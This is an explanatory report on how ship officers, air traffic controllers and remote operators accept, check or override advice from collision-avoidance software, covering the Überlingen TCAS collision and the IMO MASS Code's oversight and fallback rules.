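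The assistant seldom changed what the Antwerp respondents intended to do, whereas AIM probably influenced 11 of the Chalmers runs. These results may not conflict, because the two studies gave people different opportunities to change their minds. The Antwerp respondents had mostly found the expected answer before they saw the advice, while the Chalmers navigators had about 25 minutes in which the traffic developed and new suggestions appeared. The Chalmers researchers also inferred AIM's influence from the navigators' tracks instead of asking them about it.

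### Fears of over-reliance and lost skill

Navigators in both studies worried that advice would make officers think less. One Antwerp respondent feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another that junior officers would no longer learn to judge traffic. Others were concerned about faulty sensors and jammed or falsified satellite positions, which could lead the assistant to give wrong advice with no outward sign. Some expected more distractions and alarms. At Chalmers, participants feared that some officers would take shortcuts, and one worried about losing parts of the "art of navigation". Most thought that knowing the COLREGs might matter even more with such a system, because officers have to recognise bad suggestions.

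Some Antwerp respondents thought the system's advice would give young officers the confidence to make the safest decision, while others thought it would stop them from developing their own judgement. Either could happen, depending on whether the officer makes a plan before seeing the suggestion.

The Chalmers participants did not want manufacturers to market such systems to inexperienced, tired or poorly trained officers. This is reasonable for a system that needs a skilled person to check it, but tired officers are also the most likely to miss a ship. A simple warning that a collision is developing could help them even if they are too tired to compare several manoeuvres.

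People who manage or sell these systems are more optimistic about skill. In September 2026, The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reported the views of Torsten Pedersen, who had led the introduction of the watchkeeping aid Orca AI on 100 ships at the shipping company Seaspan. Pedersen's team used the system's data to give captains feedback on how they handled arrivals and departures, and reported immediate safety improvements. Pedersen sees the technology as a help to able and motivated crews, not a substitute for them.

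The article gives no figures, and its other main source is Orca AI's chief executive. It also describes a different use of the software, which is to give officers feedback after a voyage. With feedback, officers still make the decision themselves and then learn from it, whereas a suggestion during the encounter can replace the officer's own decision. The same company could therefore build its officers' skill through feedback while weakening it through suggestions during encounters.

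None of this work measured skill. The Chalmers participants used AIM for an afternoon at most, and the Antwerp respondents did not use a working system at all. Their fears are predictions, mostly about other people, but they are worth testing properly because they are consistent with Bainbridge's theoretical objection and draw on experience with radar and electronic charts. To test them, researchers would follow junior officers for months, with and without the system, and then compare how well they handled encounters when it was switched off.

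### How attitudes relate to conduct

The people who answered were probably more favourable to the technology than seafarers in general. The 19 Chalmers participants were unpaid volunteers. Before they started, 15 of them had a positive or very positive attitude to decision support, and none had a negative one. In Antwerp, 166 people opened the survey and 66 completed it. Most of the others left within ten minutes. Their reasons are unknown, but people with little interest in such an assistant may have been more likely to leave.

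Weber and colleagues cite a much less favourable 2018 survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals by the Nautilus Federation, a group of maritime trade unions. Of the respondents, 84% saw automation as a threat to seafaring jobs and 85% thought that unmanned, remotely controlled ships threatened safety. These questions were about removing the crew rather than advising it. More than 60% also thought that automation could make some parts of shipping safer if introduced carefully. An officer could therefore welcome AIM on the bridge and still oppose unmanned ships that would use the same software.

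Static images remove much of what makes a decision difficult at sea, because respondents have no ship to steer and lose no safe options by thinking for another minute. Jirak and colleagues suspect that the images were not realistic or engaging enough, and suggest using short videos. Videos would show how an encounter develops, but respondents would still need a way to act to show when they would intervene.

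In each Chalmers interview, three participants who had just sailed against one another discussed the system together, so a confident captain could have swayed a student. The researchers made sure that everybody answered the main questions, but this did not make the answers independent. Nearly all the participants agreed that AIM was easy to use, but that agreement may reflect fewer separate opinions than there were participants.

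Interviews are much better than simulator logs for finding out why people reject advice. A log would record only that an officer on a stand-on ship had ignored AIM's suggestion, and a researcher might attribute this to mistrust. Researchers learned from the interviews that some officers had not realised that the manoeuvre was a last resort. Making the software more reliable would not have prevented this misunderstanding, though labelling the manoeuvre more clearly might have.

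## Evidence from air traffic on rejecting a machine's solution

A navigator may reject a system's manoeuvre because of the manoeuvre itself or out of reluctance to take advice from software. Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested this with air traffic controllers. They recorded how each controller resolved a conflict between two aircraft, and a few weeks later replayed that solution as advice from a machine. The controllers rejected their own solutions about a quarter of the time.

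These controllers had nearly the same tools as the operator of the Delft ship prototype: a map of safe and dangerous headings, a proposed solution and the freedom to enter a different one. Aviation also has long experience with the opposite arrangement, in which pilots must follow a machine in the last half-minute before a possible collision, even if a controller tells them to do something else.

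### The solution space diagram

The solution space diagram helps en-route controllers, who guide aircraft between airports, choose a new heading or speed for an aircraft. It applies the geometry of the ship prototype's map to whichever aircraft the controller selects on the radar screen. *Solution-Space-based ATC support for 4DT heterogeneous aircraft-mix control* describes two related displays with the same division of work, in which the software calculates all the possible actions and the controller makes every decision.

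The researchers simplified the diagram after controllers had tried an early version. *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis (Westin, 2017), describes the simplified version as a ring around the selected aircraft that shows the possible headings at its present speed. Red segments mark headings that would bring it within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of another aircraft in the next two minutes, and yellow segments mark those that would do so in two to five minutes. The controller drags a line to a clear part of the ring to order a turn, or scrolls the mouse wheel to change the speed. Changing the speed redraws the segments.

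A ring that covers only one speed suits aircraft at high altitude, which can change speed only slightly. It would suit ships less well, because slowing down or stopping is often a good way for them to avoid a collision.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports the main experiment on whether controllers would accept advice more readily if the software solved conflicts the way they did. The researchers called this match "strategic conformance". Westin's thesis gives the details.

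Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, first handled short traffic scenarios without advice. Each scenario contained one planned conflict. Each controller dealt with the same conflict four times, but the researchers rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints to disguise it.

The controllers then handled the same conflicts again, this time with advice. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's, which also worked but might move the other aircraft, change the speed instead of the heading, or turn the opposite way. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and could enter their own solution if they rejected it. They said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

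| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Rejected | 64 of 256 | 111 of 256 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Response time when accepting | 4.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Response time when rejecting | 6.0 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The differences in acceptance and average response time were statistically significant. The percentages are safer to rely on than the counts. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives 61 rejections of the controllers' own solutions instead of 64. The totals also imply 32 pieces of advice per controller, but Westin describes only 16 runs with advice for each.

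Controllers rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions. Matching the solution to the controller's own strategy raised acceptance by 18 percentage points. If controllers would have rejected a quarter of the solutions anyway, a mismatch in strategy explains less than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions.

All the advice resolved the conflict, and the controllers accepted 66% of it, which is their specificity in the terms of the 56-run ship experiment. The air traffic experiment could not measure sensitivity because it included no bad advice. The researchers had also told the controllers that the advice would always work, though perhaps not in the best way, and had encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Many rejections may therefore have been harmless matters of preference. The experiment is good evidence that people readily replace workable solutions, but it does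 not show whether they would notice a dangerous one.

#### Accepting more when busy

The controllers accepted 75% of the advice in busy traffic and 57% in quieter traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating the advice fully. The pressure was partly artificial because the simulation ran at four times real speed, so 20 seconds of flight passed while a controller thought for five. The fastest response took about 0.6 seconds, barely enough time to see what the advice was.

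Navigators in the 56-run experiment did the opposite of the controllers and tended to take over in complex traffic. Workload may explain the difference. Each navigator had a minute or two to consider a single encounter, while the controllers had up to 14 aircraft on the screen and also had to direct them to their exit points. People may distrust a proposal when an encounter is difficult but accept it unchecked when their workload is heavy. If so, a person supervising several ships is more likely to approve a bad manoeuvre than an officer on the bridge of one ship.

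### Why they disagreed with themselves

Controllers may reject a machine's solution because they are biased against software. To test this, researchers gave five experienced controllers advice that supposedly came from either software or another controller. In questionnaires, the five preferred the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulator did not show this preference. Five people are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The controllers also sometimes accepted advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that operators agree with a system.

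A better-supported explanation is that controllers are inconsistent. Westin analysed the solutions that controllers chose without advice in three experiments. When a conflict was repeated, a controller usually kept the same general plan, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but varied the direction and size of the turn. An exact replay could therefore match the controller's plan and still differ from what they wanted to do that day. Because the runs without advice always came first, some controllers may also have learned from them and come to think their earlier solution was poor.

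Ship officers probably vary in the same way. An officer might agree with the system that the own ship should pass behind the target ship but want to turn 40 degrees instead of 30. If the system offers only "accept" and "reject", this officer has to reject a plan they agree with. Letting the officer accept the plan and adjust the size of the turn would avoid this.

#### Later experiments

*Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) repeated the test with nine trainee controllers. They accepted replays of their own solutions more often than other advice, by a margin similar to earlier studies, but the difference was not statistically significant with so few people.

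The trainees also used two versions of the diagram. According to Westin, they better understood the version that showed more about how the conflicting aircraft were moving relative to each other. That version also led them to resolve more conflicts by changing speed, alone or together with heading. The Delft ship map shows speeds as well as headings, so it might lead officers to slow down more often. Its software is strongly biased towards turns, so officers could then disagree with its solutions more often.

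In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw design guidelines from MAHALO, a two-year project on machine learning in air traffic control. In the project's simulations, 34 controllers worked with a system that learned to resolve conflicts. How closely the advice matched the individual controller again affected acceptance. When the system advised the solution it calculated to be best, controllers' responses depended particularly on the distance it aimed to keep between the aircraft. A ship system might therefore gain acceptance by letting officers set the equivalent at sea, the passing distance, without imitating them in other ways.

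Imitation also has a drawback. Westin warns that personalised software can increase trust regardless of how well the software performs. If a system learned from an officer who habitually passes too close to other ships, the officer would probably accept its proposals, but they would not correct the habit.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an airliner's last defence against a mid-air collision. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), from the German air accident investigation bureau, describes how it works. TCAS operates independently of air traffic control. It uses data from the transponders of nearby aircraft to recalculate the time to the closest point of approach every second. At high altitude, it warns the crew of traffic about 48 seconds before that point. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it issues a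 command, called a resolution advisory.

TCAS commands concern only vertical movement, such as "climb" or "descend", and the pilot should start to respond within five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were crossing at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. A delayed Airbus also needed guidance to another airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision.

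| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both crews begin to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
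| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev, a pilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller saw the Tupolev start to descend, thought the problem was solved and turned back to the Airbus.

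Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. The BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Boeing would then have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

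The Tupolev crew had reasons to give the controller's instructions priority over TCAS commands. Their flight manual called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions, although another passage prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and the international procedures left pilots free to use their own judgement. The pilots had attended a TCAS course but had not practised responding to its commands in a simulator. The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

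TCAS also had a flaw. It could reverse its commands when a crew manoeuvred the wrong way, but the conditions for a reversal were never met as the two aircraft descended together. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have reversed the commands. According to Eurocontrol's analysis, it would have kept the aircraft apart if the Boeing's crew had responded.

### How the rules changed

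Eight weeks after the collision, ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sent its member states a letter citing two existing provisions. Under the first, a controller must not try to change an aircraft's flight path once the pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre. Under the second, a pilot who receives conflicting orders from TCAS and a controller should follow TCAS. The second provision dated from 1997 but was easy to miss in a list of training objectives.

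ICAO asked states to make sure their rules and their airlines' manuals stressed the point. One reason it gave was that controllers may not know TCAS has issued a command, and so may unintentionally contradict it. In October 2002, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller said, and ICAO's amended procedures applied from 2003.

The version published by Malaysia's civil aviation authority, CAAM, tells pilots to follow the command immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Warnings that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground take precedence over the command. Under ICAO's procedures, the pilot must return promptly to the controller's instructions once the conflict is over.

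ICAO has approved ACAS X, an alternative to TCAS that works alongside it. ICAO reports that, in simulations, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20%, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals.

### When the machine should have the last word

The BFU argues that pilots should obey TCAS because, once it issues a command, they have no better basis for a decision and no time to find one. Checking with the controller would use up the seconds needed for the manoeuvre. This argument does not require TCAS to make better decisions than people in general.

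The controller's information may also be out of date. According to a safety notice reported by FlightGlobal, controllers' radar updates more slowly than the airborne system, and pilots may have sighted the wrong aircraft. In Zurich, the radar picture updated every 12 seconds, and the controller told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was ahead to the left.

Coordination is an even stronger reason not to override a command. A "climb" command is safe partly because the other crew has been told to descend. A pilot who overrides it, even for a good reason, may fly towards an aircraft whose crew is trying to get out of the way.

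#### Why the case is weaker at sea

Ships' officers usually have far more time than pilots. In the invented encounter, the officer has 21 minutes to look out of the window, call the other ship and test an alternative. A ship officer's position resembles a pilot's only in the last minute or two, when the remaining safe turns quickly run out.

Unlike TCAS, ships' systems also do not coordinate their manoeuvres with each other. If two ships meet head-on and each officer has to obey the system on board, one system may order a turn to port and the other a turn to starboard. Both ships would then turn towards the same side, as both aircraft descended at Überlingen. The COLREGs coordinate head-on meetings by requiring both ships to turn to starboard. Making officers obey software that ignores these rules would remove the main protection against such conflicting turns.

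Even software designed to follow the COLREGs would have a harder task than TCAS. A TCAS command takes priority over the right-of-way rules and usually tells a pilot only how to climb or descend. A ship's system also has to work out which rule applies and what lies to either side.

TCAS also depends on other aircraft having working transponders. At sea, small boats may transmit nothing. An officer who can see a boat that the software has missed has a better basis for a decision than the machine, so the BFU's argument would support relying on the officer in that case.

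Another reason for caution is that software that works well in open water could get in the operator's way in a harbour. Piessens, van Paassen and Mulder, in *Haptic Support for Avoiding Static and Dynamic Obstacles in UAV Tele-Operation*, tested software that steers a remotely operated drone away from danger by pushing on the operator's control stick. The software uses the same geometry as the Delft ship map. Five people with no experience of remote drone flying kept farther from moving obstacles when it was on. But all the collisions with moving obstacles while it was on happened in a narrow corridor, where the drone had to back away from an oncoming obstacle. Operators often pushed against the software when reversing, and the researchers concluded that it did not properly support manoeuvres in narrow spaces.

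#### What a rule for ships could take from TCAS

The most useful lesson from Überlingen is that everyone needs to know in advance whose order takes priority. A ship might receive conflicting orders from its software, the officer on the bridge and an operator ashore. If the crew has to choose between them during the emergency, it may lose the time it needs to manoeuvre. Every ship should also use the same priority rule, because a rule that is sensible on one ship can be dangerous if the other ship follows a different rule.

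Giving the machine the final decision would make most sense when the ships have compatible systems that have agreed on their manoeuvres, are in open water, and have too little time left for a person to check. Officers would still need to be able to override the machine to avoid hazards that the software had not detected, much as pilots may refuse a command that would endanger the aircraft. In other encounters, the operator should make the final decision, since there is usually time to do so and the operator may have information that the software lacks.

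## Remote operation in practice and the rules that govern it

Human judgement is valuable at sea because there is time to use it, but moving the operator ashore can use up some of that time. An operator who watches several vessels may first have to work out which one needs help and what surrounds it. If the communication link fails, the ship has to continue without the operator. Companies are nevertheless preparing to move officers ashore or off the bridge, and the IMO adopted its first safety code for ships operated this way in May 2026.

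Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of remote supervisor. Some monitor the incoming information and decide for themselves whether to take over, while others stand by until the system alerts them. A supervisor on standby can deal only with problems that the system has recognised. If the software misses a fishing boat, it will not alert the supervisor to it.

### One shore crew for several ships

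In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes a shore-based bridge from SEAMLESS, a research project involving the Norwegian equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime. The ships navigate by themselves, and in normal operation the crew ashore sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show that ship in detail. If several ships need help at once, another remote crew takes over responsibility.

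Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed, has no crew on board, and its operators ashore already have the detailed view. In July 2026, Marit, an electric cargo vessel built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, was still awaiting final approval and had two people on board who could take control if necessary.

Krogness describes the shore bridge but does not say how many ships each crew handles or what a ship does if the link fails or nobody answers. The project that Workboat365 reported on had permission for two vessels per operator.

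Showing operators less information lets them watch more ships, but it also weakens their check on the system. In the invented encounter, a system that assigned high confidence to its port turn might not classify the crossing as difficult. It would then raise no alert, and the operator would see the turn only if it counted as critical information. For the operator to catch such errors, the system would have to raise an alert for certain manoeuvres, such as any port turn by a give-way ship in a crossing, even when it detected no problem.

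### An ore carrier with nobody on the bridge

The South Korean company Polaris Shipping is studying a different arrangement, in which the crew stays on the ship but leaves the bridge. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes the agreement to study this for a 325,000-tonne ore carrier. The bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. Avikus, which makes autonomous navigation software, will define how the system works. Its parent company, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, will work out the changes to the ship, and the classification society ABS will review safety and compliance.

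This is a concept study, so nobody has yet tested the arrangement at sea. Polaris will use data from its own ships, including crew response times, to set the boundary between human and automated operation. Avikus is further ahead with software that assists a crew on the bridge. According to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, that system has DNV's type approval and comes as standard on HD Hyundai's new ships. The approval is for assisting an officer who is present, and it does not show that the system can operate alone while the officer is asleep.

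| | SEAMLESS shore bridge | Polaris ore carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Status in mid-2026 | Research project | Concept study |
| What the software decides | Ordinary navigation and when to alert the crew | Navigation while the agreed low-risk conditions last |
| What people decide | What to do after an alert | Navigation at all other times |
| Ships per crew | Several, with no figure given | One |
| If the crew is busy or does not answer | Another crew takes over if several ships need help; no procedure given for silence | Still to be defined |

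The response time determines how early the alert must come. Suppose the ore carrier meets another ship head-on at 12 knots each, so they close by 0.4 miles a minute. The officer needs two minutes to judge the encounter and wants to start turning at 3 miles. The captains surveyed by Wróbel and colleagues put the time to reach the bridge and understand an emergency at 2.9 minutes on average and 10 minutes at most. The alert would have to come when the ships were 5 miles apart for the average captain and nearly 8 miles apart for the slowest.

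A large ship with a working AIS transponder is usually easy to detect at that distance, but a small wooden boat may not be. Some boats would therefore be detected so late that the software would have to avoid them by itself, even with a full crew on board. The study should measure both how quickly officers get out of bed and how often the software would have to act alone.

### What operators have not published

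None of these descriptions covers how often a person ashore or on call has stopped a manoeuvre, was right to stop it, or entered a better one. They also include no near misses, though some may have occurred.

The reported benefits concern cost and emissions. Krogness writes that using Reach Remote 1 cuts emissions by 90% and the need for crew by 75%, but gives no source for the figures. These reductions depend on replacing a large ship with a small one, and Krogness points out that remote operation alone would not bring the same environmental benefits to cargo ships, which still have to carry freight. The people quoted come from Kongsberg Maritime and the research institute SINTEF, both of which are helping to develop the technology. In the Polaris study, ABS is to review the concept independently, but it is also a party to the agreement.

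Japan has run larger trials under MEGURI 2040, a project to prepare autonomous ships for commercial use. It told IMO's Maritime Safety Committee that the second stage involved four vessels and two remote operation centres. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) includes these numbers but no results. Because a centre can have several operators on duty, the numbers do not show how many vessels each operator was responsible for.

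A useful report from any of these projects would give the number of encounters, the number of manoeuvres the system proposed or carried out, and the number that people stopped. Independent navigators would judge a sample of both the stopped and the accepted manoeuvres. Without the accepted ones, readers couldn't tell whether operators rarely intervened because the software was good or because they weren't paying attention.

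### How distance changes the work

A short delay on the link matters much less in open water than in a harbour. At 12 knots, a ship moves about 12 metres in two seconds. That could be enough to hit a quay when someone ashore is steering by hand, but it hardly affects a course change ordered several miles from another ship. An operator who sets a course and speed, as in the Delft prototype, can therefore tolerate more delay than one who controls the rudder directly.

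A longer interruption is more serious. The ships in the invented encounter would close 1.4 miles during a five-minute failure, and the operator would then need more time to understand what had changed. The software on board must therefore be able to choose and complete a safe manoeuvre without help from shore, even if the operator normally makes the decision.

Operators ashore also lose the view from the window, the sound of another ship's whistle and the feel of the ship's movement. Cameras and microphones can replace some of this. Zhang and colleagues list day and night cameras, sound detectors and small drones that scan ahead of the ship. But all of these depend on the link to shore, and video needs much more capacity than a list of ship positions. If the link slows and the ship stops sending video before other data, the operator has only the positions the software has calculated. The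 operator can still judge whether the proposed manoeuvre suits those positions, but can no longer check whether the positions themselves are right.

Supervising several ships makes simultaneous calls more likely. If each ship needs its operator for a share p of the time, and their needs are independent, the chance that at least one of the other ships needs help when one calls is

1 − (1 − p)^(N − 1)

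where N is the number of ships. If each needs three minutes of attention an hour, p is 5%. The chance is then 5% with two ships, 14% with four and 30% with eight. It would be higher if all the ships were in the same fog bank or busy strait, because they would then tend to need help together.

Handing one of the ships to another crew, as the SEAMLESS design does, solves the problem only if that crew is free and has time to learn the situation. Zhang and colleagues found in their review of 100 studies that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies, and this arrangement combines the two. Keeping a reserve crew that already follows the traffic would be safer but would reduce the staff savings.

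### What the MASS Code asks for

The MASS Code took effect on 1 July 2026, and its full text is in the addendum to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use the word "should". Most set a goal and leave the technical solution to the designer and the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Autonomous ships have no privileges over other ships under the Code and must still follow the COLREGs.

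The Code covers cargo ships to which SOLAS, the main international safety convention, applies. IMarEST's *MASS Code*, an article from a professional institute for marine engineers and scientists, describes these as ships above 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small, and a ship that only crosses the Oslofjord makes no international voyage. The Polaris ore carrier fits these criteria much better. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable, but some of the best-known remote operations may remain under national rules.

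#### The master and the remote operators

Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times and has the means to intervene. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. This requirement does not limit how many ships one master may be responsible for.

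The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator either. The flag state approves a minimum crew for each ship, on board and ashore. A centre that operates several ships also needs a plan for sharing watchkeeping and other tasks, and every flag state concerned must approve it. The designers must describe which tasks go to people and which to software, so that the flag state can assess the operators' expected workload. If a centre adds a second ship, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind its approval. Leaving the limit to flag states is sensible because two ships in open water may be less work than one in a harbour, but it also allows two countries to approve very different numbers of ships per operator for similar work.

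Remote operators should hold at least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers, and should have extra training in remote operation. A flag state may accept experience ashore in place of sea time when an operator renews a certificate. This would help operators with families or disabilities stay in the profession. However, after some years, the people expected to recognise a bad manoeuvre could be people who have not recently handled a ship in traffic.

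#### Oversight and takeover

Operators should be able to understand the system's output, supervise the system, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it. They should have "ample time" and enough information to build situation awareness before taking responsibility. The override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. If control passes between a ship and a centre, or between two centres, only one of them should have control at any time, and both should show which one has it.

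Operators should also "always be able and prepared to take over" automated functions, without risk to the task. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with an ore carrier whose officers are asleep, or with one person looking after several ships. The designers could answer that the officers are prepared as long as the alert comes early enough. The flag state would then have to decide how early is enough, because the Code gives no number of minutes. It could start from the takeover times that researchers have measured or surveyed.

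#### Explanations and alternatives

The Code does not require a system to show the operator why it chose a manoeuvre. Software should be "transparent and explainable" in all its decision-making, but the details mainly concern whether staff understand the technology, how it was developed and how to operate it. A training course and good documentation might satisfy this. Other provisions come closer to requiring an explanation during the encounter: the system should make its information and analysis accessible "as necessary", for example, and an alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do. A flag state could reasonably use these provisions to demand a display of reasons, but a designer could also argue that a red symbol on a chart is enough.

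The Code also does not require the system to accept an alternative manoeuvre from the operator. Operators should be able to adjust or override what the system does, and to give it "timely input and direction". A touch screen like the one in the Delft prototype would meet this goal, but a switch to manual steering might too. The software should give feedback on the operator's actions where necessary. This could include a warning that a chosen course leads to a collision, but the Code does not require one.

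IMO is stricter about the voyage plan than about collision avoidance. The system should not use or modify the plan until the master has checked and approved it, and there should be a way to review and change it. The section on avoiding collisions does not require approval for manoeuvres, which should be timely, based on a risk assessment, and unlikely to create another intolerable danger. A system that acts unless somebody stops it is therefore acceptable in principle.

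Both sets of provisions apply when a manoeuvre takes the ship far from its planned route. The system should keep within set limits around the route and alert the master if conditions require a deviation from it. Suppose the limit in the invented encounter is 3 miles to either side. The port turn would take the ship past it after about 20 minutes, well before the ships were closest. With the starboard turn, the ship would be less than 2 miles off the route when the ships passed, so it could turn back before reaching the limit. A designer could use such limits to require approval for unusually large detours while letting the system make ordinary turns by itself. But a sharp, mistaken turn at close range might never reach the limit.

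#### Alerts nobody answers

Under the Code, designers should keep the number of alerts low, with one alert for each situation where practicable. The system should show how urgent each alert is and sort alerts by ship. An operator should be able to pass a ship's alerts to someone else. A warning of a dangerous target ship should appear where the operator can use the collision-avoidance function. The master should have access to the alerts at all times.

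Under the Code, if nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should also sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. The Code has no equivalent provision for collision alerts, although it refers designers to IMO's general standard for bridge alerts. The difference matters because a second alarm would not be enough for an unanswered collision alert. The ship must eventually turn, slow down or hold its course, even if nobody responds.

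#### Fallback when the link fails

Each ship should have an operational envelope, a description of the conditions in which it can operate safely, including weather, traffic, communication coverage and the tasks given to people. If one system fails but the ship can stay within its envelope, it can carry on in what the Code calls a degraded state. If it can't stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state, a response that the designers have planned and tested in advance. If that also fails, a contingency plan applies.

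The communication link should keep working after any single failure, and the ship should send the most important data first when capacity falls. If the link is lost, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary and notify its operators. The Code does not specify whether the ship should then stop, anchor or continue. It also does not list an operator's failure to respond as a trigger for the fallback state, though designers could include it because the envelope covers the division of tasks between people and software.

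No single fixed response to a lost link would be safe in every encounter, as the invented encounter shows. If the own ship loses its link while it has to give way and then holds its course, the ships pass only a third of a mile apart, so stopping early would be much safer. Suppose instead that the target ship, which is the stand-on ship, loses its link just after the officer on the own ship has turned 40 degrees to starboard to pass behind it. If the target ship could stop at once, the new course would take the own ship within 0.2 miles of it. The stop would therefore make a safe manoeuvre dangerous, although the officer would have about half an hour to notice.

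The fallback therefore has to depend on the traffic, and the ship must keep detecting and avoiding other vessels after it loses contact. The Code allows for this by suggesting that more than one independent fallback may need to be available. IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, by a specialist in autonomous ships, calls fallback possibly the most complex part of the Code. It warns that companies and classification societies may each reach different answers on how a ship can detect that it is nearing its limits and what evidence would show that its response is safe.

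### Testing the system and its supervisor

Classification societies would do much of the work of turning the Code's goals into tests. Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, explain how DNV researchers would test a collision-avoidance system. Their paper is about the trust of the people who test such systems, and it discusses the problem without measuring anybody's trust. The method combines simulation with human judgement:

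1. A program creates an encounter by choosing the weather and the positions, courses and speeds of the ships.
2. The collision-avoidance system steers its ship through the simulated encounter.
3. Another program scores the result against criteria based on the COLREGs.
4. A search method uses the score to create new encounters in areas where the system did badly.
5. A human tester examines the overall results, checks individual encounters and investigates anything suspicious.

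The method can cover far more encounters than a person could, but vague rules are as hard to apply in the scoring program as in the system it tests. If both programs draw the line between head-on and crossing at the same angle, the scoring program will not flag the error when the system misjudges a ship just outside it, though an experienced tester might. Vasanthan and colleagues therefore want testers to choose some encounters themselves, drawing on past accidents, known weaknesses and unusual cases.

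Checking encounters at random would be a weak safeguard. If a share q of the encounters that passed should have failed, the chance of finding at least one in n random checks is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If one result in a hundred is wrong, a tester who checks 100 encounters has a 63% chance of coming across at least one error, and needs about 300 checks to raise that chance to 95%. If one in a thousand is wrong, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 checks. The chance of finding an error is lower still, because the tester must also recognise it. An operator who supervises a reliable system faces the same difficulty, but a tester can pause and ask a colleague.

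The safety standard for autonomous ships is also uncertain. Under the Code, they should be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be, but Vasanthan and colleagues point out that human behaviour is hard to measure, so there is no firm baseline for comparison. An autonomous ship could also be safe by itself and still confuse officers on nearby ships.

Software updates are another problem, because a small change to a cost function could alter many manoeuvres. Vasanthan and colleagues found that existing European rules did not explicitly require new software tests after an update. The Code partly closes this gap by calling for another survey after major changes, including updates that may affect a software system's compatibility, security or stability. An update that only made the ship turn to port more often might not clearly fit any of those categories, so a flag state would be wise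 to ask for the encounter tests to be repeated.

All of this mainly tests the software. To test the supervision, an assessor would have to put operators in front of the real display, with the planned number of ships, and include faulty manoeuvres and link failures. Under the Code, remote operators should take part in validating the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified, which would allow such a test. However, the Code sets no minimum share of faulty manoeuvres they must catch and no maximum share of good ones they may stop.

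Kei (2026), a vice-president at ABS, writes in *MASS Momentum* that developers have paid too little attention to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them. There is also no common benchmark for autonomous navigation. Kei recommends combining simulators, including full replicas of a bridge, with trials at sea. The Code supports such trials by allowing flag states to issue provisional certificates for a limited time and area, with extra protection such as a different mode of operation. Keeping two people on board, as on Marit, is one way to provide that protection.

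### The route to a binding code

IMO plans to use the voluntary period to gain experience. Its timetable, in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), has four dates:

- **December 2026:** the Maritime Safety Committee's working group starts to develop a framework for collecting experience.
- **2028:** work begins on a mandatory code.
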